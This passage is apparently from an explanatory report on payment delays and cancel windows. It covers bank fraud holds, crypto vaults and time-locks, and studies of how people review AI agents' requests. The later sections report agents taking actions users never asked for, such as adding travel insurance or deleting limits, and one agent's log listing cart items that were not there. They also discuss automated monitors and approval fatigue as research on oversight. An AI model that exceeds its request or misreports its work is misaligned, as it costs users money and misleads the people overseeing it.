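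It is unclear why the Reserve Bank dropped the one-hour delay. MK, in *RBI draft*, reports that the new rules follow public feedback on the April paper, and IANS quotes a statement about giving customers more control over how their payment channels work, but neither explains the decision. Some of the drawbacks listed in the April paper are likely reasons, especially the cost to banks and the conflict with instant payment.

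The draft is open for public comment until 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would take effect in July 2027. They would also give customers a "stop switch" that blocks all new payments from an account but leaves existing recurring payments running. If an agent had already signed Maya up for a monthly subscription under such a mandate, the switch wouldn't stop the next instalment.

Delays for suspicious transfers may still return in another form. India's Supreme Court has pressed banks to spot payments that don't fit a customer's past behaviour and suspend them temporarily, according to the Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026). Such suspensions would be closer to the British approach than to a fixed one-hour delay for everyone.

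### Do the delays work?

Singapore's 24-hour hold began in October, too late to have affected the scam figures in the press release. Scam cases fell by 26% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and losses fell by 12.6%. ABS also credits the banks' security measures with preventing S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of the year. If anything, the decline in scams before October makes the hold harder to assess, because scams might have kept falling without it.

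The best-known British figure is a forecast. The government expected the benefits of the change to exceed its costs by £87.7 million over the period it looked at. This is the overall net present value listed by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's estimates of what new rules will cost (RPC, 2024). The government made the estimate before the rules took effect, so it isn't based on a count of the scams they stopped.

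Banks may hold better British figures. The FCA expects firms to record the number and value of the payments they delay, how long each delay lasts, why they suspected fraud, and whether they eventually completed or refused the payment. It planned to collect this information through normal supervision at first and to consult later on a permanent system. Some respondents had asked it to count true and false alarms separately, and those counts would be the most useful.

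Even a large number of cancelled transfers wouldn't prove that a hold works. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 transfers for a day, 50 of which are scams, and customers cancel 60. The bank could announce 60 cancellations even if only 20 of those were scams and the other 40 customers had second thoughts or found another way to pay. In that case, 30 scams would still have gone through, and 910 people would have waited a day for a legitimate transfer.

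Some of the 20 may lose the money anyway. Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that a victim who trusts the fraudster may react to a refusal by paying through another bank. The first bank would then record a success even though the victim was no better off. The FCA said banks can also use the delay to talk customers out of paying by other means. To find out whether this works, someone would have to follow victims across banks or ask them weeks later whether they lost the money.

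A fair test would compare similar transfers with and without a hold. A bank could randomly vary the waiting time among payments that just meet its threshold, then count the confirmed scams and the complaints from customers whose legitimate payments arrived late. If that isn't possible, a regulator could compare customers just above and just below Singapore's S$50,000 threshold before and after October 2025. Total national losses are a much cruder measure, because police campaigns, bank software and fraudsters' tactics all change at the same time.

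### Does the scam outlast the hold?

The argument about psychological pressure depends on the pressure ending before the hold does. This seems plausible in a rushed scam. Someone told that thieves are emptying their account may send the money within minutes and realise the mistake soon after hanging up. A one-hour hold would help that person, provided the fraudster ends the call.

Other scams last much longer. In a "digital arrest", fraudsters pose as police or other officials and keep the victim on a phone or video call, supposedly under arrest. Business Standard reports over 21,900 complaints about these scams in India between January and August 2026, involving more than ₹6.47 billion. That is about ₹295,000 per complaint, more than three times the average for all reported payment fraud in 2025. Callers who can keep someone on the line for an afternoon can outlast a one-hour hold. The totals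 don't measure how long victims stayed under the callers' control, which a regulator would need to know to choose between a one-hour and a one-day hold.

Investment and romance scams are even harder to stop with a delay, since the victim may have trusted the fraudster for weeks before sending any money. Another 24 hours would make little difference unless something new happened. A fraudster who knows the rules can also prepare the victim for the wait. Saying "Your bank will hold this until tomorrow, which is normal, so just leave it" would be enough to defeat the Singaporean hold, because the transfer goes through if the victim does nothing. If the bank instead rejects the transfer or requires a trusted person's approval, the fraudster has to persuade someone to act.

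So what happens during the wait matters a good deal. Singapore's hold and India's April proposal rely mainly on the customer reconsidering, though the Indian paper also proposed that banks warn the payer about suspicious transfers. In the UK, the bank must use the time to make enquiries, and the FCA thinks banks will probably need staff whom customers can talk to in a branch or by phone. Unlike waiting alone, a phone call that names the particular scam gives the victim a reason to doubt the fraudster.

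### Lessons for agent purchases

When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, nobody is pressuring the user. If Maya's agent orders boots in the wrong size, she'll want to cancel as soon as she reads the notice, so the window only has to be long enough for her to see it. A bank's 24-hour delay is therefore no guide to how long the window should be. Even if bank delays stop scams, that wouldn't show that people notice an agent's errors, because spotting a wrong size is a different task from resisting a fraudster.

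The comparison is closer if a fake shop deceives the agent. The agent is then in Asha's position and Maya is in Ravi's. She is a good person to ask because she hasn't seen the fake reviews or the countdown clock that persuaded the agent to buy. Under the November draft, a fraudster would gain nothing if Maya missed the notice, so it is a better model than the April draft for the most suspicious purchases. For everyday shopping, the same default would block many good orders to catch a few bad ones.

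Most agent purchases would fall outside these bank rules. India left merchant payments out of both its plans, and the FCA says the British rules don't cover card payments initiated by the recipient, as when a shop charges a card. The rules matter more when an agent pays by bank transfer, for example to buy a used bicycle from a private seller, because the listing may be fake and the buyer may have no chargeback.

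An agent that pays this way also needs to know when a bank is holding its payment. British banks already handle orders from payment initiation services, which are apps that start a transfer from a customer's account at the customer's request. The FCA expects banks to treat these orders like the customer's own unless they have objective reasons not to. Some respondents to its consultation warned that a bank could delay a payment, leading the shop to assume that the customer had cancelled, and the money could then arrive days later. The app can't cancel the payment in the meantime. The FCA decided not to make banks tell the app about the delay, but said it would consider the issue in its wider work on these services.

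This could lead a shopping agent to buy the same thing twice. Suppose the agent pays for Maya's boots by bank transfer on Monday and the bank holds the payment. By Tuesday the shop has sold the boots to someone else, so the agent buys a pair from another shop. On Thursday the bank releases the first payment. Maya has now paid for two pairs but received one, and she needs a refund from the first shop, which thought she had changed her mind. The agent could avoid this by treating a missing confirmation as "status unknown" and checking with Maya or her bank before buying again.

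## How do cryptocurrency vaults enforce a delay?

A cryptocurrency vault puts a time-lock on every withdrawal, which means the blockchain blocks the withdrawal until a set time has passed. During the wait, the owner can cancel by using a separate recovery key to send the funds somewhere safe. If the owner does nothing, the withdrawal goes ahead.

The delay matters more for cryptocurrency than for a card payment because the owner usually has no later remedy. Insurance Journal's *Crypto ‘Insurance’ Might Not Protect Customers From Theft* (2026) notes that stolen tokens are gone instantly, with very little recourse, and that crypto wallets have no equivalent of US deposit insurance. Reversals do happen, but they are drastic. After an attack on August 30, 2026, the operators of the Cronos blockchain discarded 11,000 blocks, erasing nearly two hours of everyone's transactions (Daodu, *Crypto.com's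 Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, 2026). Daodu says Bitcoin and Ethereum couldn't do the same.

### Why the app can't enforce the wait

To spend cryptocurrency, a person signs a transaction with a private key, which is a long secret number. The network accepts any valid transaction with the right signature, whichever app produced it. If Maya's wallet app waits 24 hours before sending large payments, a thief who copies her key can use another app that doesn't wait.

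WAIaaS, the agent wallet with a 15-minute queue for mid-sized payments, enforces the wait in its own software. This prevents an agent that has to make every payment through WAIaaS from skipping the wait, but it wouldn't stop somebody who has the wallet's key.

A time-lock on the blockchain attaches a waiting period to the coins. Every computer that checks transactions will reject an attempt to spend them before the period ends, even if the signature is correct.

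A vault starts the delay only when someone tries to withdraw coins. An ordinary Bitcoin time-lock isn't enough because it locks coins until a fixed date. Before that date the owner can't spend them either, and afterwards a thief with the key can take them at once.

### How a Bitcoin vault works

Suppose Maya keeps one bitcoin in a vault with a one-day delay. The stages below follow the basic template in Wang's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults*, a report from MIT's Digital Currency Initiative.

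1. Maya moves the coin into the vault. From there it can go only to a waiting stage.
2. Someone with the spending key starts a withdrawal. The transaction appears on the public blockchain, and the time-lock begins.
3. Maya's phone notices the transaction, or a watchtower does. A watchtower is a service that monitors the blockchain for her.
4. If Maya started the withdrawal, she waits a day and then sends the coin to its destination.
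5. If she didn't, she immediately redirects the coin to a recovery address that she chose when she set up the vault.

Wang's example of the threat is a July 2026 hack that affected Coldcard hardware wallets, in which attackers reconstructed private keys and drained more than 5,200 addresses. Vaults would have given the owners time to move their coins, if the attackers couldn't reconstruct the recovery keys too. It makes sense, then, to create the recovery key in a different way from the everyday one. *BIP 345* (O'Beirne and Sanders, 2023) suggests generating it on an old computer, copying it onto paper and destroying the computer. This would be far too awkward for daily spending, but Maya may never need her recovery key.

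The modern form of the idea dates from 2016, when *Bitcoin Covenants*, by Möser, Eyal and Sirer, proposed a new instruction for Bitcoin's scripting language. Bitcoin's rules can check who is spending a coin but not where the coin goes next. The new instruction would check that the next transaction carries a given amount and matches a given pattern. *Bitcoin Covenants* calls this kind of restriction a covenant, after the clauses in property law that limit how an owner may use land. A vault needs a covenant so that the spending key can send the coin only to the waiting stage.

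The delay in the paper's example is 100 blocks, or about 17 hours at Bitcoin's usual ten minutes per block. Using the recovery key sends the coin into another wait of the same length, which can also be interrupted. If a thief steals both keys, Maya can interrupt each withdrawal the thief attempts. With a long delay, she needs only about one transaction per attempt.

Neither Maya nor the thief ends up with the coin this way. Möser and colleagues concede that the thief could offer to stop in return for a share, but they argue that having to contact the victim makes the theft costlier and gives the police a lead. According to Bitcoin Optech, some other vault designs let the owner destroy the money so that the thief can't profit. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020) points out that in the simplest vaults the recovery key can send the coin anywhere, which makes the key well worth stealing.

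Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016) compares a vault to calling the bank about a stolen credit card. The comparison slightly overstates the protection a vault offers, because a cardholder who notices the theft a week later can still dispute the payments, while a vault owner has to act before the coin leaves.

### Vaults that work on Bitcoin today

Bitcoin hasn't adopted covenants, but an owner can imitate them with transactions signed in advance. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes such a system. Maya creates a temporary key and uses it to sign two transactions, one that starts a withdrawal and another that sends the coin to her recovery address. She stores both transactions, moves the coin to an address that only the temporary key controls, and deletes the key. Nobody can then sign a different transaction, so the coin can move only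 as the signed ones allow.

This works, but several things can go wrong. The blockchain can't check that Maya deleted the key. If she loses the stored transactions, she can lose the coin. She also loses any second deposit she sends to the same address, because the signed transactions don't cover it.

Transaction fees are another weakness. People who send bitcoin pay a fee to have the network process the transaction, and the fee rises when the network is busy. The fee Maya fixed two years ago for her recovery transaction may then be too low for it to go through in time, so she could lose the coin even if she spots the theft and responds within minutes.

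For shopping, the fixed amounts are the biggest problem. An agent can't pay $37.20 for something it found this morning if Maya had to choose the amount when she set up the vault. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) describes a variant by the developer Jeremy Rubin that is closer to an allowance, releasing an equal share of the balance at regular intervals and keeping the rest in the vault. But Maya would still have to fix the schedule in advance, and the price of bitcoin could halve in the meantime. The same work reports another developer's advice to split savings between several vaults, so that one missed withdrawal doesn't cost the owner everything.

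### OP_VAULT and its successors

O'Beirne and Sanders tried to remove these problems with OP_VAULT, a pair of new Bitcoin instructions proposed in 2023 as Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 345 (BIP-345). The owner could withdraw part of the balance, leave the rest in the vault, and choose the recipient and fee at the time of the withdrawal.

Choosing the recipient at the start of the wait also helps whoever is monitoring the vault. Wang notes that in vaults that leave the recipient open until the end, a theft looks exactly like a genuine withdrawal until the money leaves. If the first transaction specifies the recipient, a watchtower can check it against Maya's list of trusted addresses. A notice about an agent purchase should name the shop for the same reason.

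OP_VAULT could allow recovery without a key, since the coins can only go to the address the owner chose earlier. A watchtower could then rescue the coins without being able to steal them. But a stranger might be able to interrupt genuine withdrawals, so the proposal also lets owners require a key.

O'Beirne and Sanders also describe using vaults to protect against robbery. If the withdrawal takes a week and the recovery address has an even longer lock, an owner can prove to an armed robber that nobody can hand over the money today.

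The OP_VAULT proposal (BIP-345) never took effect. In May 2025, O'Beirne (2025) explained in *Withdrawing OP_VAULT (BIP-345)* that a newer instruction, OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY (BIP-443), had essentially replaced it. The newer instruction is more general and can build the same vaults. BIP-345 is now marked "Closed" and lists BIP-443 as its proposed replacement.

Wang finds that OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY, an older proposal than BIP-443, suits simple vaults in which the owner fixes every payment in advance, while BIP-443 is best for partial withdrawals and for choosing the recipient later. Two related proposals, BIP-446 and BIP-448, received their numbers in February and March 2026 and were still drafts when Bitcoin Index's *BIP446 and BIP448* described them. All four proposals need a change to Bitcoin's rules, and for now Wang considers pre-signed transactions the most practical way to build a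 vault.

### A delay for smart-contract wallets

Ethereum and similar blockchains don't need new rules for this. They run small programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and decide when to release it. Many people and companies keep funds in Safe, a smart-contract wallet that accepts add-ons called modules. One of these, the Delay module, makes payments wait. Its source code, which the blockchain explorer Gnosisscan publishes, works like this:

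- **Queue.** An approved key submits a payment. The module records the time and a digital fingerprint of the details, and publishes the recipient and amount.
- **Cooldown.** Nobody can carry out the payment until a set time has passed.
- **Execution.** After the cooldown, anyone can tell the module to make the payment. The details must match the fingerprint, so nobody can switch the recipient at the last moment.
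- **Expiry.** The owner can set a deadline, at least 60 seconds after the cooldown ends. Once it passes, the payment can't go through.
- **Skipping.** The module works through the queue in order, using a counter. To cancel a payment, the owner moves the counter past it.

Moving the counter past a transaction also cancels everything still queued ahead of it. If the queue holds a grocery order, a train ticket and then a suspicious transfer, Maya can't cancel the transfer straight away without cancelling the other two. She could wait for those two to go through first, but if the agent queued all three within a minute, she would have less than a minute to cancel the transfer.

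A payment that fails, for example because the account doesn't have enough money, can also hold up every payment behind it. The counter doesn't advance until the payment succeeds or expires, or until the owner skips it. Zeal's *Clear Gnosis Pay delay queue* explains how to clear a stuck queue so that Gnosis Pay, a payment card that uses the Delay module, works again.

The expiry setting is useful for agents. A smart contract doesn't act by itself, so someone has to trigger the payment after the cooldown. Without an expiry, a payment nobody triggered in March could still go through in September, after Maya has forgotten about it.

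A module protects the account only if no one can bypass it. A contributor to the Safe forum discussion *Self-locked assets for individuals* warns that the account's owner can remove modules, so a thief with the owner's key could remove the delay before taking the assets. Optimism's *Safer Safes* describes an extension that addresses this by delaying the owners' own transactions. But the extension doesn't delay transactions made through modules, including those of an agent connected that way.

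### Three minutes at Gnosis Pay, two days at Coinbase

Gnosis Pay closes the gap differently, by replacing the account's owner with an address that nobody can use, according to its *About GP Safe*. The customer's own wallet then has to send transactions through the Delay module, typically with a three-minute wait.

Gnosis Pay's help page describes the three-minute delay as time to cancel a suspicious transaction. Its developer documentation gives a different reason. When a customer pays by card, the shop gets an approval before the money moves on the blockchain. Without a delay, the customer could withdraw the money in between and leave the payment uncovered. The card is also frozen for three minutes during a withdrawal, for a similar reason.

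Gnosisscan's log for one Delay contract shows five transactions between October 2025 and January 2026, each executed exactly 185 seconds after it entered the queue. Software evidently triggered them as soon as the wait ended. Three minutes is plenty of time to settle a card payment, but it gives an owner very little time to notice a transaction and cancel it.

Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, requires customers withdrawing from a standard vault to approve the request from two email accounts. The vault then holds the withdrawal for 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel it with immediate effect. This combines a confirmation prompt with a cancel window, so a thief needs access to both email accounts and has to go unnoticed for two days.

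Coinbase holds the keys and enforces this delay on its own systems, not on the blockchain. The delay protects against a thief who has a customer's password, because the thief still has to go through Coinbase, but not against one who steals Coinbase's keys.

Coinbase is closing its vaults. Coinbase's *Vaults* says customers can't create new ones and that the company will move existing balances into their main accounts. Coinbase now offers "transfer protection" instead, which can require a delay, several approvers or both when money leaves the account. Customers can limit it to transfers above a certain amount. Coinbase says it is making the change because the new settings improve security "without restricting access to assets". Money in a vault was kept separate from the rest of the account, whereas customers can trade protected money freely and face the delay only when they send it elsewhere.

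That seems a better model for agent purchases too, since it delays only the risky step. Coinbase automatically carries over the old settings for vault balances of $10,000 or more, and for balances between $1,000 and $10,000 that make up over half of a customer's portfolio. Everyone else will lose their delay unless they set up transfer protection themselves.

### An agent with its own key

A wallet for a shopping agent can combine these parts. Suppose Maya puts $5,000 of digital dollars in a smart-contract account and gives her agent a key that can start payments. Payments of up to $100 go through immediately, up to a total of $200 in any 24 hours. A payment that exceeds either limit waits 24 hours, and Maya can cancel it with a separate key. Without the daily total, a thief could empty the account with 50 payments of $100. Gnosis Pay has a similar allowance that refills over time.

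On Monday at 10:00 the agent finds a used laptop for $900 and queues the payment. Maya gets a notice showing the price and the seller. She is happy with the purchase and does nothing, and the seller receives the money on Tuesday at 10:00.

Suppose a thief copies the agent's key and uses it at 1:00 on Wednesday morning, when the account holds $5,000 again. The thief takes $200 immediately and queues a transfer of the other $4,800. Maya sees the alert at 8:00 and cancels the transfer, so she loses only the $200. But the thief still has the key, and can take another $200 on Thursday and queue the rest again. Maya therefore also has to revoke the agent's key, and the wallet should let her cancel the transfer and revoke the key with one button.

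If nobody is watching, the time-lock only delays the theft by one day. The thief triggers the transfer at 1:00 on Thursday and gets Maya's full $5,000.

A watchtower could cancel payments for Maya while she is asleep or travelling. It might stop every payment above $1,000 to an address she has never used, unless she approves it. But those payments would then go through only with her approval, so the cancel window would become a confirmation prompt for them. An agent that shops around also pays new addresses all the time, so a strict list would stop many good orders. An address list wouldn't help if the agent ordered the wrong laptop from a trusted shop, so Maya would have to read the notice to catch that mistake.

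What happens if a thief steals Maya's key depends on what the key can do.

| What Maya's key can do | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Cancel queued payments | Block her larger purchases, but take nothing |
| Send the balance to one fixed recovery address | Disrupt the account, but the money stays hers |
| Send a queued payment to any address | Wait for the next large purchase and redirect it |
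| Control the Delay module as its owner | Cut the wait to zero and take everything |

The last row is a risk for anyone who builds this with the Delay module, because the owner who can skip a payment can also change the cooldown and approve new keys. Maya might carry the owner's key on her phone, believing that it can only cancel. Other time-lock contracts separate these roles. SEAL's *Timelock Configuration*, guidance from a group of security specialists, describes one that lets a team name a separate canceller. With such a contract, Maya could keep the cancelling key on her phone and the owner's key in a drawer.

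If a thief has both the agent's key and a key that only cancels, Maya can still cancel each attempted theft, but the thief can also cancel her purchases. She would need the owner's key to replace both keys.

### What delays did in real incidents

Cryptocurrency projects use time-locks to protect changes to their own software as well as payments. Three incidents in 2026 show that this protection depends heavily on the details of the time-lock.

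In the first, operators gained time by stopping whole blockchains. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that had been winding down since June. That bought enough votes to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker moved $1.8 million to Ethereum before operators paused Neutron and then the connected Cosmos Hub network. Cosmos Hub stayed down for about 24 hours while its operators moved some of the attacker's tokens to a wallet under shared control.

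The pause worked like an improvised time-lock, but it made every Cosmos Hub user wait for a day. A time-lock on the vote's result would have delayed only the attacker, and it would have started before the $1.8 million was moved out. For it to work, someone would still have had to read the proposal on a network most people had stopped using.

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285.3 million on April 1, 2026, according to the security firm BlockSec (2026). *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (Garcia, 2026) gives a similar figure. The attacker tricked two of the five members of Drift's Security Council into signing harmful transactions in advance. Signed transactions on Solana normally expire quickly, but these used a durable nonce, which keeps a signature valid indefinitely. The attacker could therefore collect the approvals and use them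 later.

The signatures had no expiry. The attacker spent weeks preparing, but Drift described the takeover itself as rapid, which left the signers little chance to discover what they had approved. An expiry would have made the old signatures useless, and a public wait after the takeover would have given the council a chance to see the result and stop it. SEAL recommends this kind of last check, in which the complete transaction is visible on the blockchain after people have signed it, but doesn't think the delay has to be long.

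A time-lock delayed the repair of a pricing error at Moonwell, a lending platform. In February 2026, a faulty setting valued a token called cbETH at just over $1 instead of more than $2,000. Moonwell's customers borrow against tokens such as cbETH, and automated traders can seize the tokens if their value falls too far. The traders repaid about $1 of debt for each cbETH they took. Moonwell's managers limited new loans and deposits within minutes, but correcting the price required a vote and then a five-day time-lock, according to cryptonewz (2026). About 181 borrowers lost roughly $2.68 million between February 14 and 18, MEXC reports.

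Rekt's *Moonwell* says an AI model helped write the faulty code in the original change, which then passed automated review, human review and a vote. The change probably also went through the five-day time-lock. If so, anyone had five more days to notice that a $2,000 token was about to be priced at $1, but the delay gave reviewers no reason to look again.

Moonwell could limit loans at once because that step was exempt from the delay. An agent's wallet should likewise let Maya cancel a payment or revoke a key immediately, even if raising the spending limit takes a day. Replacing the recovery key is harder to classify. If a thief has stolen the old key, Maya wants the replacement to take effect immediately, but if the thief is requesting the replacement, she needs the delay.

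## Do people catch more mistakes when asked to approve or when given a chance to cancel?

No published study appears to have compared a confirmation prompt with a cancel window for a shopping agent. The nearest evidence comes from tests of how well people review an AI agent's requests, and from older experiments on approval and veto with pilots and simulated drones. In the agent tests, people let through 24% to 86% of the harmful or unrequested actions they saw, depending on the task and the display.

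If a person misses a confirmation prompt, the purchase doesn't go through, so a prompt fails only when the person looks at an unwanted purchase and approves it. With a cancel window, an unwanted purchase also goes through if the person doesn't see the notice before the window closes. If a person sees 70% of notices in time and stops 60% of the unwanted purchases among them, they stop only 42% of unwanted purchases overall.

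### How often people say yes

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. It published both figures to promote auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

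A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are bad. A perfect reviewer approves 990, or 99%, while someone who never reads the requests approves all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by one percentage point, and a user who approves 97% rejects more requests than the perfect reviewer.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests they look harder at plans. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a sensible one as a matter of taste.

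The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of them had one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

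A shopping agent that flags two orders a week won't wear anyone out like this by itself. The risk is greater if the same assistant also asks about emails, calendar entries and files, since Maya may stop reading any of its prompts, including the ones about money. Her answers can also mislead an agent that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If an agent stops asking about a shop because Maya has said yes five times, it may be relying on approvals she gave without thinking.

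### What people miss when they are asked

To measure how many mistakes people catch, researchers have to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual.

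People did better in an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke an instruction the user had given at the start. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file built from the full invoices. The tool and the recipient are both fine, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

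When a conventional prompt briefly described the action, people approved 55% of the bad requests. That fell to 43% when the prompt gave the exact details, and to 33% when it also showed the original instruction and a log of the agent's steps. A fourth version stated the combined effect of those steps in a sentence or two, and people approved 24%. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. Approval of good requests fell only from 92% to 86% across the four versions, so people weren't just refusing more of everything.

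This result applies well to purchases, whether the agent sends a cancellation notice or a confirmation prompt. If Maya asked for waterproof boots and the agent chose a pair that isn't waterproof, a message that only says "Hiking boots, $180" gives her no way to spot the mistake. To catch it, she needs to see her original request next to the order.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the experiment closest to shopping. In it, 113 American participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 60% of the overreaching ones. But 35% of these participants approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.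 They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

The money wasn't real, and some participants may have wanted a lounge pass, so an approval wasn't always a mistake. Still, a shopping agent could plausibly add small extras like this, and a third of participants approved them with the price displayed.

| What people reviewed | Bad requests among those they saw | Bad requests they stopped |
|---|---|---|
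| Commands from a coding agent | One per session | 14% |
| Office requests, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Office requests, with the combined effect stated | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Errands and small purchases | 7 of 18 | 60% |

People caught far fewer bad requests when these were rare. This makes sense, because someone who has just found two problems expects a third. But the tasks also differed, and "Add $12 travel insurance" is easier to judge than a line of code, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from rarity. For a shopping agent, the effect of rarity matters in deciding how strict the flagging rule should be. Maya is roughly in the position of Yan's participants if the rule flags five orders a month and two are mistakes, but closer to that of the coders if it flags 50 to find the same two.

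People can also check carefully and still miss mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that can browse the web. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, and one of the nine attempts failed. In that attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the cart held only two. In a harder task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

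The researchers then designed a better display and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Many justified a wrong answer by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. Similarly, a shopping agent's long explanation of how it compared 14 shops could make Maya more confident in an order for the wrong size.

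*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) also describes a study with 12 people. The tasks and several quotations match those in the first part of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' work, so the two papers probably draw on the same sessions and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Mozannar and colleagues add that six participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the cart, because they saw little risk in it, while four wanted to approve high-risk steps such as payment. These opinions about when to ask come from people who already knew AI agents, and they don't show whether a prompt at the payment step catches more errors.

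A company also can't find out by asking its customers whether they read the prompts. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses. The research began with a small study of everyday AI use, then tested 36 people on programming tasks.

### How much of this is fatigue?

Repetition weakened people's responses to browser warnings long before they used AI agents. In 2015, a team from Brigham Young University, the University of Pittsburgh and Google scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. The visual response dropped sharply after the second showing, according to a summary in tianpan.co's *The Are-You-Sure Confirmation Step Your Users Learned to Click Through*. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 research showing that people accept consent dialogs without much thought if the dialogs resemble familiar ones, and a 2013 study in which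 a warning's effect depended strongly on its design.

Anthropic's experiment found a similar decline within a session, with testers refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. But even early on they missed about five out of six, so fatigue can explain only a small part of their failures. Most testers presumably couldn't tell that the command was dangerous, or weren't reading closely from the start.

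Asking people less often also did not make them more likely to catch mistakes in Yan's study. For a second group, an AI model approved the actions that looked safe and showed people only ten of the 18, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They received about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

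It isn't clear why the third group was so lenient. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel that the checking was already done. The comparison isn't clean, because Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, and its members saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". And 18 prompts in about ten minutes may be too few to tire anyone. But the study does show that people can approve many actions without thinking, even when the list of prompts is short.

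An automated check could do some of the reviewing, as auto mode does for code. Among real coding sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen the mode themselves, so they may have used the two for different work. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse than manual approval for someone who reviews every action carefully. In shopping, software could easily detect that a price was above Maya's limit, but not that her sister had just given her the same headphones.

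### Approval and veto in cockpits and drone control

In a 1978 report on undersea robots, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6, the person has a limited time to veto before it acts. Researchers have since tested both levels, usually calling the first "management by consent" and the second "management by exception."

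In Olson and Sarter's survey, pilots had said they strongly preferred consent. Olson and Sarter (2001) then tested how well it worked in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either an instruction had conflicting goals or the automation carried out a sound instruction incorrectly. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

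Pilots did worst with conflicts of the latter kind, especially when the automation did more than they expected. In an example from Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach when a pilot enters a new landing runway. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check only that the computer has done what they asked. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error because the page was so cluttered.

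Shoppers can make much the same mistake. Suppose Maya asks her agent for boots. She sees boots on the screen and approves, without noticing that the agent has also accepted a $9 monthly membership to get free delivery. The membership would be just as easy to miss in a cancellation notice with the same wording. Olson and Sarter tested only consent, so their results show that approval can fail badly but not that a veto would have worked better.

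Ruff and colleagues compared asking for approval with giving a chance to cancel, in two studies where people supervised up to four simulated drones. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, summarises the results. In the 2002 study, people performed best and were most aware of what was going on when asked to approve. In the 2004 study, there was no difference between the two methods.

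Cummings and Mitchell ran a similar experiment. Twelve people, mostly students and military personnel, each supervised four armed drones in a simulated attack on air defences. In three versions of the software, a drone fired only when the operator told it to. In the fourth, it armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Operators occasionally learned by chat message that commanders had removed a target from the list.

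Operators with the veto had less to do, and they seemed to understand the current situation best. Yet they hit more of the removed targets than operators in two of the three other groups. Cummings and Mitchell suspect complacency, in which people let the computer act without checking its actions against new information. But there were only three people in each group, and the differences in these errors weren't statistically significant. Workload had a clearer effect. Across all four versions, operators hit seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones.

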